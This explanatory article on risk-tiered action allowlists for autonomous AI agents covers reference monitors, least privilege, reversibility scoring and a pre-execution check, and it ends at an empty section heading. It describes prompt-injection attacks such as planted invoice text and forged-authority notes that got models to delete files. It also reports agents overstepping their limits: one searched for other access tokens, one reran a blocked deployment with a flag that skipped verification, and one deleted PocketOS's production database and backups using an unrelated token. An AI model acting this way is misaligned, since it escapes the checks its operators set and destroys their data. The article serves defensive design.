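# Risk-tiered action allowlists for autonomous AI agents

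## What an action allowlist is and why it sits outside the model

An action allowlist is a list of the things an AI agent may do. A program checks each action the agent proposes against the list, runs those on it and refuses the rest. In a risk-tiered allowlist, actions are grouped by the harm they could do. Some run immediately, others run only under certain conditions, and the most dangerous never run. Computer security engineers worked out the idea in the 1960s and 1970s for shared machines, where people who had no reason to trust each other ran their own programs. It matters again because language models now send messages, change files and spend money.

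### From the model's output to an effect

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model that a surrounding program runs in a loop and connects to other systems, so that some of its text triggers operations in those systems. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) also distinguishes agents, which act, from ordinary language models, which mainly generate content. Each connection is a tool, a function with a name, a description and a set of arguments. An action is one call to a tool with the arguments filled in, such as "send this text to this address".

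An office assistant agent at a small company might read and send email, edit customer records, pay invoices and run commands on the company's server. When an employee types "pay the invoices that came in this week", the surrounding program passes the request and descriptions of the tools to the model. The model calls the email tool, receives the text of an invoice for €1,840, and outputs a short structured block with the name of the payment tool, the payee, the account number and the amount.

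The block is only text, so no money has moved yet. The model never runs anything on its own, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The surrounding program extracts the arguments and calls the bank with the company's credentials, and the bank makes the transfer. The program then gives the bank's reply to the model as new text, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

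The natural place to enforce an allowlist is between the block of text and the call to the bank, where a check can stop the action or let it through. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's program usually can't check a call to one of these tools until it has finished. For these tools, the customer's main decision is whether to switch them on.

### Why the list names what is allowed

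The company could instead use a denylist, which lists what the assistant must not do and allows everything else. Suppose the denylist forbids deleting customer records, paying more than €5,000 at once and emailing the customer file to outsiders. The assistant then follows text that someone planted in a message and uses a little-known function of the email tool to forward all incoming mail to a stranger. The denylist allows this because nobody thought to forbid forwarding. An allowlist would block it despite the same oversight, because it refuses any action that no entry permits, a rule known as default deny.

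The classic argument for allowlists comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which includes the idea among eight design principles and credits it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly because their work stops, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, which normal use may never reveal.

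Products often relax the default of refusing unlisted actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user about them, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, though a separate mode refuses anything the user has not approved in advance. Users can also write deny rules, which take precedence and so can make exceptions to a broad permission.

Default deny gives less protection as the allowlist's entries get broader. If the office assistant's allowlist includes "run commands on the server", it permits nearly everything, including deleting the customer database that the records tool would have guarded. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that permits anything after `devbox run`, a command that starts other programs inside a development environment. That rule also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current directory. In one of its modes, Claude Code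 drops the broad rules known to allow arbitrary code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete. This is expected, because a list of rules to drop is itself a denylist.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The usual rule for deciding what goes on the list is least privilege, which comes from the same 1975 paper. Under this rule, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder gave two main reasons: an accident or error does less damage, and there are fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse of a privilege. An assistant that needs one folder on the server should hold credentials for only that folder.

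Some engineers want more than a fixed minimum for agents. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to depend on its current task, so that an agent asked for creative writing cannot delete files. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C passes on a stricter rule suggested in an online exchange: a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Taken literally, this would stop the office assistant from paying any invoice that arrived by email, because no company lets strangers make payments from its account. The rule is a sound warning, but the company still wants its invoices paid, which is one reason for a middle tier with conditions.

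The mechanism that enforces such limits is older still. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed that one of those people was hostile and could write programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. An agent's allowlist amounts to one row of that list when it is drawn as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells.

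Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but suspended this check whenever the operating system did work on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test fully.

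The office assistant can fail in the same ways. If the bank credentials are in a file on the server, the command tool can pay an invoice without passing the payment check. If the assistant can edit the file that holds the allowlist, the mechanism is not tamper-proof. A table lookup followed by a comparison of amounts is small enough to test, unlike a large language model.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, carry the design over to agents in three steps. The model proposes an action from a finite set *A* of action types. A fixed checker that contains no language model then computes

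σ(action, arguments, context) → {allow, deny},

where the context includes who the user is and which data the session has touched. If the answer is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real call. They state as a theorem that no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside *A*, or one for which σ gives "deny". The result follows almost directly from its conditions, namely that σ is correct and that every action passes through it. Meeting those conditions is where the engineering lies.

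### Four causes, one check

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of the four can lead the office assistant to make the same payment to an account that is not in the company's supplier register.

- Overeagerness: a transfer bounces, and the assistant finds another account number in an old email and tries that one, though nobody asked it to.
- Honest mistake: the assistant copies a customer reference into the field for the account number.
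- Prompt injection: an attacker has hidden text in the invoice which tells the assistant that the supplier has changed banks.
- A misaligned model: the assistant pursues a goal of its own and needs the money for it.

The first is well documented. In one post, Anthropic described an incident from its internal log in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking. Mistakes can also happen in ordinary tasks. Díaz and colleagues describe an agent that is told to email Mike about a project and picks the wrong Mike. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not then see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates every model for misalignment.

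A rule that allows payments only to registered accounts blocks the payment in all four cases, and nobody has to work out which case it is. This is the main advantage of checking actions, since a model's motives are hard to determine but the account number is in the call. Unlike an attacker, a confused agent won't usually look for a gap in the check, but well-meaning agents still need a strong one. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent, with no attacker involved, ran it again with a flag that skipped verification.

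### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

Writing "pay only registered accounts" in the assistant's instructions is simpler than enforcing the rule outside the model, but less reliable, because a model receives its instructions and the text of a stranger's email in one stream. David C argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between instruction and data and only predicts the next token, the unit of text it reads and writes. He compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending commands and data separately. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have as clean a fix, so he wants safeguards that limit what the system can do without relying on a model. Bhattarai and Vu propose the same remedy but see more value in the SQL comparison, which they take to show that changing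 a system's architecture works better than vigilance.

Leong (2026) tested how often instructions fail in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, giving models a file-deletion tool and two stored notes. One note told them to preserve the files, and the other, a forgery that claimed high authority, ordered a purge. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the claim of authority, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62% respectively. This test used a single attack wording and models that are no longer the newest, and the system prompt did not forbid deletion. Across 50 varied prompts and 29 model endpoints, the average fell to between 1.2% and 20%, depending on which calls are counted. In a separate test, with different prompts and an explicit prohibition, it was 1.76%. Instructions probably help a good deal, but a company that pays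 hundreds of invoices a month cannot treat them as a boundary if they fail once or twice in a hundred attacks.

Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a Google design for an agent that issues refunds. The design puts the limits outside the model partly because a model update or a change to the prompt can alter how the model responds to the same instruction. A rule in ordinary code changes only when someone edits it.

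Leong also tested an external monitor. None of the 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted area succeeded, including 34 made through links that would have fooled a simple check of the file path. Because the checks are deterministic, this shows that the code worked as written, but it does not measure how well the monitor would resist a determined attacker.

### What the check cannot guarantee

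In the same experiments, the monitor allowed a component with a valid permission to delete files inside the permitted area in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor worked as designed each time, but it had no way to check whether anyone wanted those files deleted.

Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit for their own design. The design guarantees that actions are authorised, but not that the model behaves well or that a permitted action is wise. Someone whom the policy allows to send email can still send a harmful one. If a registered supplier sends the office assistant a bill that the company disputes, the payment still passes the check because the account is in the register.

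The checker also depends on the policy and data it is given, and either can be flawed. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, makes explicit that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy, and that it can apply a rule correctly but still use a wrong address from a compromised directory. The check relies on the supplier register in the same way, so anyone who can edit the register can redirect payments without changing the check. The assistant should therefore not be able to edit it.

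### Permission and sandbox

A permission determines whether the agent may attempt an action, while a sandbox limits what a running process can reach, whatever it attempts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent, determines which files a command can change and whether it can use the network, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Programs that a command starts inherit the sandbox's limits.

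The office assistant needs both because of its command tool. Suppose it asks to run a script called `report.py`. A permission check covers the script's name but not its behavior, and the script may open the customer file and post it to a website. Anthropic warns that its rules against reading a file do not stop a script that opens the file itself, and recommends the sandbox for that. *Kairos* (2026) notes that monitors at the level of tool calls observe only the actions an agent declares, so it places its own monitor where data enters and leaves the isolated environment. *Tether* (2026) monitors the requests that a command makes to the operating system and infers from them whether the command read, copied or uploaded something. Because the exact flow of data cannot be recovered in general, it cautiously assumes that more may have happened than did.

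A sandbox that lets the payment tool reach the bank allows fraudulent payments as well as correct ones. Anthropic notes that sandboxes also need upkeep, since someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

### Fixed rules and a second model

The checker can be a fixed rule or a second language model that reads the proposed action and judges it. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), the dominant defence for agents is a deterministic policy outside the model, while *Tether* reports that many production systems use a second model as the reviewer. These findings are compatible because *ConfGuard* is describing research systems and *Tether* is describing products.

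A rule that allows email only to colleagues gives the same answer every time, but it would allow a message to either Mike. A second model might infer from the request which Mike the employee meant, but an attacker might also manipulate it. Díaz and colleagues therefore argue that neither method is enough alone, because fixed rules lack context and can block too much useful work, while a model's judgement offers no firm guarantees. Anthropic reduces this last problem by hiding the agent's own prose and the results of its tools from the reviewing model, so planted text cannot reach it directly. The reviewing model still fails Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test a language model completely.

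When a fixed list is combined with a second model, it matters a great deal which one makes the final decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, the list allows harmless tools and the model decides on most other calls. An action nobody foresaw therefore runs if the model approves it, so the system no longer denies by default. For the office assistant's payments, it is safer to let the second model block actions the list permits but not approve actions the list refuses. Claude Code already applies this order to scripts that users attach to check each call, since a deny rule still blocks a call the script has approved.

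## Sorting actions by abuse potential and reversibility

A tiered allowlist needs a rule for deciding which tier each action belongs in. AWS's guidance for companies that run agents on its cloud, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, uses three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk actions also run, but an operator is notified. Actions that are high-risk or irreversible wait for a person to approve them. Many recent schemes are similar. Such rules are hard to apply because "risk" covers several properties, and an action often rates high on one but low on another.

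### Five criteria

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects in the time available without too much expense or effort. The office assistant can discard a draft email with no lasting effect, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Many ordinary business actions are only partly reversible. A traveller who cancels a flight can usually book it again, though perhaps at a higher price.

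Abuse potential is how attractive and useful an action is to someone who wants to misuse it. Exporting the customer file has high abuse potential because criminals pay for such files, while renaming a folder has almost none.

How much harm a call can do depends on its arguments as well as the tool, since the same payment tool can move €40 or €40,000. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to the cloud, therefore gives each call, rather than each tool, a level from R0 to R3 based on reversibility and reach. Searching a calendar is R0, saving an unsent draft is R1, and emailing an outsider is R2. Deleting the few records that match a filter can rank below deleting every record with the same tool.

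Reach, which engineers often call blast radius, is the number of people or systems an action affects. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system, warn that the three factors tend to rise together, so a company can't estimate them separately and multiply the averages. They also count permissions the agent has never used, as a bank counts credit a customer hasn't drawn, because those permissions can be used when something goes wrong.

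An undo helps only if someone notices the problem while the action can still be reversed. A 48-hour recovery period helps if people discover a deletion the next morning, but not if they discover it a week later. If the assistant pays a fraudster instead of a supplier, the company may find out only when the supplier sends a reminder a month later. Banks delay some payments partly for this reason.

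### Misuse and accidents

Medicine shows why abuse potential needs its own scale. Methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, is a controlled drug in the United States because people want to take or sell it without a medical reason. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is not controlled, since hardly anyone wants to misuse it. But a slightly wrong dose of warfarin can cause bleeding or let clots form, so patients need regular blood tests. A single scale of danger might rate the two drugs the same, which would hide the fact that methylphenidate needs limits on who can get it and warfarin needs careful dosing.

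Software actions divide in the same way. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) sets an agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action, according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether someone can undo it. Zeltser writes that an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes can safely read every mailbox, but that one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. That ranking is right for accidents but reversed for misuse, because a thief who controls the agent gains far more from reading everyone's mail than from deleting a message.

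An undo feature works well against accidents, but an attacker who controls the agent might also empty the recycle bin or avoid notice until the recovery period ends. Actions with high abuse potential therefore need limits on who can receive the money or data, even if they can be undone.

Recent rubrics for agents cover misuse only indirectly. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) grades tools from 1 to 5 by scope of impact, reversibility and the sensitivity of the information involved. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) uses reversibility, visibility to outsiders and whether the action transfers value. Sensitive information and money attract thieves, so both rubrics catch many of the actions that a direct measure of misuse would. But neither rates how much a wrongdoer would want the action, whereas US drug law considers potential for abuse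 first.

### The Controlled Substances Act

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and a drug's schedule determines rules such as whether a pharmacist may refill a prescription. The U.S. Code requires three findings before a drug can enter a schedule, with exceptions for treaty obligations and certain precursors.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence |
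|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence |
| III | Less than in I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence |
| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited dependence relative to III |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited dependence relative to IV |

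Schedules I and II have the same wording on abuse and differ mainly on medical use, so schedule I is not simply a list of the most dangerous drugs. The Act's original lists put heroin in schedule I and fentanyl in schedule II. Schedules III to V are defined by comparison with neighbouring schedules, so officials have to rank drugs without needing to measure abuse in any unit.

To make these findings, the Attorney General must consider eight factors, which stand in the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024):

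1. how open the drug is to abuse, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. what research has shown about its effects on the body
3. how much scientists know about it in general
4. how people have abused it in the past and abuse it now
5. how widespread, lasting and serious that abuse is
6. the risk to public health, if any
7. its liability to cause psychological or physical dependence
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

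The law divides the judgement between two officials and doesn't specify how to weigh or combine the factors. The health secretary evaluates the science and reaches conclusions that bind the Attorney General, who can't control a drug if the secretary recommends against it.

### What carries over to software

Whether a dangerous drug belongs in schedule I or II depends on whether doctors need it. A similar test can separate forbidden actions from conditional ones, based on whether the agent needs the action. For example, paying a supplier and changing a supplier's account number are about equally useful to a fraudster. But payments are the office assistant's job, while account numbers change only a few times a year and an employee can enter them. The company should therefore put conditions on payments and forbid the assistant to change account numbers.

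The eighth factor, which covers immediate precursors, also applies well to agent actions. The Attorney General may place an immediate precursor in the same schedule as the drug made from it, or in a less strict one, without the usual findings. Changing an account number is a precursor of a fraudulent payment, and creating an access token is a precursor of anything the token permits. The Act doesn't allow a substance to be scheduled solely because it is a precursor of a precursor. An allowlist needs a similar limit, since almost every action helps make some harmful action possible.

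The Act also treats the same substance differently depending on its form. In the original lists, certain preparations with up to 1.8 grams of codeine per 100 millilitres were in schedule III, and weaker ones with up to 200 milligrams were in schedule V. The Attorney General can exempt a mixture altogether if its other ingredients remove the potential for abuse. An allowlist can likewise put the full customer file, one customer's record and a table of monthly totals in different tiers, although all three come from the same database.

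Other parts of the Act don't transfer. Dependence has no counterpart in software. The fourth and fifth factors rely on a record of abuse built up over decades, which a new tool doesn't have. The effect of a software action also depends on the system that receives it, whereas a drug has much the same effect in every hospital. Most importantly, the three findings leave out ordinary mistakes, which is why warfarin is in no schedule. A company that sorted actions by abuse potential alone might let its assistant delete the customer database, because a thief would gain little from deleting it.

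### Scoring a plan

Iyer and Babu turn tiers into numbers. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, controls which tools an agent can see at each step. Low-risk tools only read, medium-risk tools make reversible or limited changes to the user's own data, and high-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving a transfer of value. A program searches for a sequence of tool calls that leads from the current state to the goal, and picks the sequence with the lowest score:

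score = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ riskᵢ.

Here cᵢ is the cost of step i, which is 1 in the experiments, and riskᵢ is 0 for a low-risk step, 1 for a medium-risk step and 4 for a high-risk step. The company chooses λ, the weight given to risk relative to length, which is 2 by default.

The weight of 4 is meant to stop the program from choosing one irreversible action over a short chain of reversible ones. At the default setting, a high-risk step has a penalty of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, and a medium-risk step has a penalty of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Two medium-risk steps have a lower total penalty than one high-risk step, three have the same, and four have a higher one. If only the risk weights are counted, four medium-risk steps equal one high-risk step and five exceed it.

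The claim therefore holds for chains of two medium-risk steps, but raising λ does not extend it to chains of four. Four medium-risk steps add 4 + 4λ to a plan's total and one high-risk step adds 1 + 4λ, so the high-risk step always adds 3 less, whatever the value of λ. If the office assistant could clear a folder either by deleting it or by moving four files to an archive, the program would choose the deletion. Comparing plans first by the number of high-risk steps, and by length only to break ties, would fix this for chains of any length. Iyer and Babu also describe 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step add more than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would be enough at the default setting.

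A gate limits the damage from such a choice. It hides a medium-risk or high-risk tool from the model until the program has recorded a specific authorisation, such as "recipient confirmed". The deletion would then lead to an unnecessary request for approval, but the agent could not delete anything without that approval. This protection depends on what counts as approval. In the benchmark, the tool that reads a file also establishes "deletion approved" for it. Iyer and Babu specify that such tools must take the authorisation from verified metadata or an explicit user action, never from the text. A real company would probably still want a separate confirmation.

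Iyer and Babu tested the method with seven language models on 80 tasks, using three versions of a planted instruction for each task. An earlier method that selected tools only by need let 25% of the planted instructions trigger a high-risk call, while none did so with the gate. The 25% matches the share of tasks into which they had built a dangerous shortcut, so it does not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. In a test with a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction, the rate returned to 25% when the planted text could forge an authorisation.

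These results show that the gate works when the risk labels are right, and people assigned those labels using the rubric. Two annotators disagreed about whether creating a draft is low-risk or medium-risk, and about whether updating a calendar event is high-risk if it can move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu gave each disputed tool the higher label because a label that is too high only adds a gate. That is a reasonable default for a few tools, but it assumes that requests for approval impose almost no burden.

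### Looking for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action can be reversed before running it. First, a person who knows the business assigns one of five relations to every tool that changes something, and a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for their confidence in that annotation.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Another tool restores the old state | *w* |
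| Bounded reversibility | Reversal works while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool offsets the effect at a loss, such as a cancellation fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The action uses something up | 0 |
| External side effect | The effect leaves the system | 0 |

When the agent proposes a call, the program reads the current state from the database and searches for a sequence of tools that would reverse the call. The score of the sequence is the score of its weakest step. The program refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80. With full confidence in the annotation, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.90 and passes, while one that loses 25% scores 0.75 and fails.

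Because the program takes the minimum, a plan with one irreversible step always scores 0, however many reversible steps it also has. Iyer and Babu's sum lacks this property. But a minimum does not reflect accumulation, so a hundred small reversible changes score the same as one. The scale is also coarser than it looks, since the 979 plans that passed in one set of runs had only four different scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81).

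Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task reward, a score for how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. In the airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models, including from 0.351 to 0.462 for Qwen3-8B, but fell for the two that had scored highest without the program. In the shop it fell for five of the six models, including from 0.455 to 0.213 for GPT-OSS-120B. The program most often blocked that model from returning delivered goods (150 times), an action that has effects outside the system but that a shop has to allow.

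Even the airline improvement may come entirely from refusing changes in general, rather than from searching for ways to reverse them. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that accepted only exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080 in a comparable test. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, reward does not measure prevented harm, and they had no labels showing which blocked calls were harmful.

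The shop results show that irreversibility is a poor reason to refuse an action outright. Most useful work for customers eventually has effects outside the system, through a payment, a delivery or a message. Irreversible actions that the business needs belong in the conditional tier.

### Harms that need a preventive limit

AWS's strictest tier still allows an action once a person approves it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that some harms need a limit that makes the action impossible. They start from bank capital, which a bank can hold in reserve against bad loans because money lost can be replaced with other money. But money can't undo the theft of a dataset, so a company has to prevent it.

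To make the argument precise, they give a company three controls: review, reversal and prevention. Prevention means making some share of catastrophic actions impossible, for example by removing the permission they need. The company also sets a limit on its average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose that, without prevention, about 0.59% of sessions end in an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. These sessions alone make up about 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 59% of $50,000, or just under $30,000. In general,

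average loss in the tail ≥ θ × min{1, p / (1 − τ)},

where θ is the smallest catastrophic loss, p is its probability in the worst scenario considered and τ is the cut-off for the tail, here 0.99. If the company will accept an average of only $2,500, no amount of review or reversal is enough.

Nagaraj and Lee's arithmetic is correct, but their result depends mostly on the assumption that neither review nor reversal affects catastrophic losses at all. This is true of reversal by definition, since the losses are irreversible. It is doubtful for review, because a person can prevent a transfer by refusing to approve it. An approval step that holds the action until someone answers is therefore an imperfect form of prevention.

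Their simulation is a better case because review does stop some catastrophic actions in it. Even with a great deal of review, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still ended in an irreversible catastrophe. An agent that runs a million sessions a year would cause about 660 catastrophes. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative, but at any error rate above zero, more sessions mean more catastrophes. At the simulated rate, an office assistant with 300 sessions a year would cause one catastrophe every five years. A company might accept that if the catastrophe is a lost payment of €2,000, but probably not if it is the loss of its customer file, so it should forbid the assistant to send that file out at all.

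### Reversibility belongs to the system

The same action can belong in different tiers on different systems. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* has three language models label each tool from its name and description alone. A tool named "delete file" therefore gets the same label whether the system moves the file to a recycle bin or permanently deletes it, a difference that only someone who knows the system can identify.

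Several techniques make actions easier to undo. Soft deletion hides data and erases it only after a set period. A snapshot copies the data at one moment, so restoring it loses anything entered since. A staged commit collects changes and shows them to a person before any takes effect. A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment, though it may leave a fee or an entry in the records. Email can also be undone if the mail server holds each message for ten minutes before sending it.

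With one of these in place, a company can often move an action to a lower tier, as long as the agent can't disable the undo. If the office assistant can both delete customer records and empty the recycle bin, soft deletion offers little protection against an attacker. It may not offer much against an overeager agent either, which might empty the bin as part of tidying up.

None of these techniques can take back information that someone outside has already read. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't change its customers' names and home addresses. Restoring a database snapshot doesn't remove a thief's copy. Disclosure to outsiders therefore stays in a high tier however good the backups are.

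### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion on April 24, 2026 shows why such arrangements matter. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in a single call to Railway, its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It tried to fix a credential problem there by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold live data.

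The call needed an access token, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove web domains, according to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. But the token covered the whole account and also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one workspace or project did exist, but that the token creation process steered people towards more access than they needed. Those narrower tokens limit where a script can act, but not which operations it can run. A token for the staging environment would probably have protected the live database, although it would still have allowed more than managing domains.

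PocketOS could not use its backups to recover because the same call could remove them. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy PocketOS had elsewhere was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. The same operation therefore belonged in different tiers depending on how the request arrived, and agents usually take the less protected route.

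Railway, which also keeps disaster backups at another site, eventually recovered the data, but too late to spare PocketOS's customers. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and rental companies were already facing people who had come to collect cars and whose bookings they couldn't find. A definition of reversibility therefore has to include the time available to undo the action. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

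Before Railway's change, a company should have forbidden its agents to delete volumes through the API. With the delay in place, the action could move to the conditional tier, as long as the agent cannot shorten the delay. Nobody attacked PocketOS or profited from the deletion, so a scheme based only on abuse potential might have missed the danger.

### Sorting the office assistant's actions

Reviewers can disagree even when they share a definition. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), co-author Shaad Sufi reviewed 150 tools against a draft register that sorted them into five reversibility classes, R0 to R4, and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. The top class grew from 34 tools to 65. The differences came partly from questions such as whether it matters that outsiders saw the effect before someone undid it, who must be able to carry out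 the recovery, and whether a merely possible failure counts. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the figures don't measure how often two independent reviewers would agree. But a company that writes its own tiers should expect to answer the same questions.

The table below sorts eleven of the office assistant's actions. It assumes that the customer database keeps old versions of each record and holds deleted records for 30 days.

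| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one supplier's invoices | Free | Changes nothing and exposes little |
| Save a draft reply | Free | Nothing leaves the company, and anyone can delete the draft |
| Correct a customer's phone number | Free | The database keeps the old number, and an error affects one customer |
| Email a customer | Conditional | The company can't recall the message, but the job requires it |
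| Pay a registered supplier | Conditional | Attractive to fraudsters and hard to recover, but the job requires it |
| Delete one customer record | Conditional | Recoverable for 30 days, but people may not notice in time |
| Read the entire customer file | Disputed: free or conditional | Changes nothing, but makes a large leak possible |
| Move a meeting with a client | Disputed: free or conditional | Easy to move back, but the client receives a notice |
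| Change a supplier's account number | Forbidden | A precursor of fraud, and an employee can do it |
| Send the customer file to an outside address | Forbidden | Attractive to thieves, affects every customer and can't be undone |
| Delete backups or shorten the 30-day period | Forbidden | Removes the undo on which other entries rely |

Letting the assistant read the whole customer file poses little risk of accident, because reading destroys nothing, but it makes misuse easier. Once the file is in the model's input, an attacker needs only one outgoing message to steal it. The rubric in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* could place this action at level 1, as a read-only tool, or at level 3, as access to sensitive data. The best choice probably depends on what else the assistant can do in the same session. Reading the file is fairly safe if the assistant can't contact outsiders,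 but if it can, the company should allow the read only under a condition. Tiers for single tools can't express this dependence, a limitation Iyer and Babu note in their own tiers.

People also disagree about moving a client meeting, because the calendar entry is easy to restore but the client may already have rearranged a day around the new time. *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts rescheduling with notices to attendees in R2, alongside sending email to outsiders. A small design firm might find that too strict, while a law firm with court deadlines on its calendar would want at least that much control. The company can base the rule on the arguments of the call, letting the assistant move ordinary meetings freely but requiring approval for any entry that an employee has marked as a deadline.

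## Checking each proposed action before it runs

Once a company has sorted actions into tiers, a program has to check every call the agent makes against them. The program allows the action, refuses it or escalates it to a person, who decides. The pseudocode below combines steps that several recent designs share.

```
handle(call):
    action  = standardise(parse(call))        # any error: refuse
    facts   = look up what the rules need in trusted records
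    verdict = decide(action, facts)
    log(action, verdict, rule, version of the rules)
    if allow:     run the action with a narrow credential, log the result
    if refuse:    return the reason to the agent
    if escalate:  ask a person; after approval, decide again

decide(action, facts):
    if the emergency stop is on                        -> refuse
    if any forbid rule matches                         -> refuse
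    if no allow rule matches                           -> refuse
    if a matching rule needs an approval not yet given -> escalate
    otherwise                                          -> allow
```

### From the model's text to a log entry

Parsing turns the model's text into a typed action, which consists of a tool name and arguments of declared types, such as a date, an amount or an account number. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not a standard, requires the checker to refuse any request it can't parse. If the checker crashes instead, the program that called it determines whether the action runs.

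In the standard form, each value can be written only one way, so an account number with spaces matches the same number without them. The program should then send the bank this standardised action, not the model's original text. Otherwise the checker might read "1.840" as one thousand eight hundred and forty euros while the bank reads it as one euro eighty-four.

Many rules also need facts that are not in the call, such as a supplier's registered account. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into rules and takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the user has approved a transfer, that statement therefore doesn't affect the verdict.

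Forbid rules come first, as in Claude Code. The policy language Cedar has this order built in, according to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), whereas Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, settles conflicts by the order in which it loads rule sets. Escalation comes last because nobody should have to approve an action the rules would refuse anyway.

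Saha requires the log entry to be in durable storage before the permission goes out. If the program then crashes, the log shows a permission without a result, and someone can investigate. Each entry also identifies the version of the rules in force. Otherwise, an employee could loosen a rule, act, and then restore the rule, and the log would not show the change.

### Two payments

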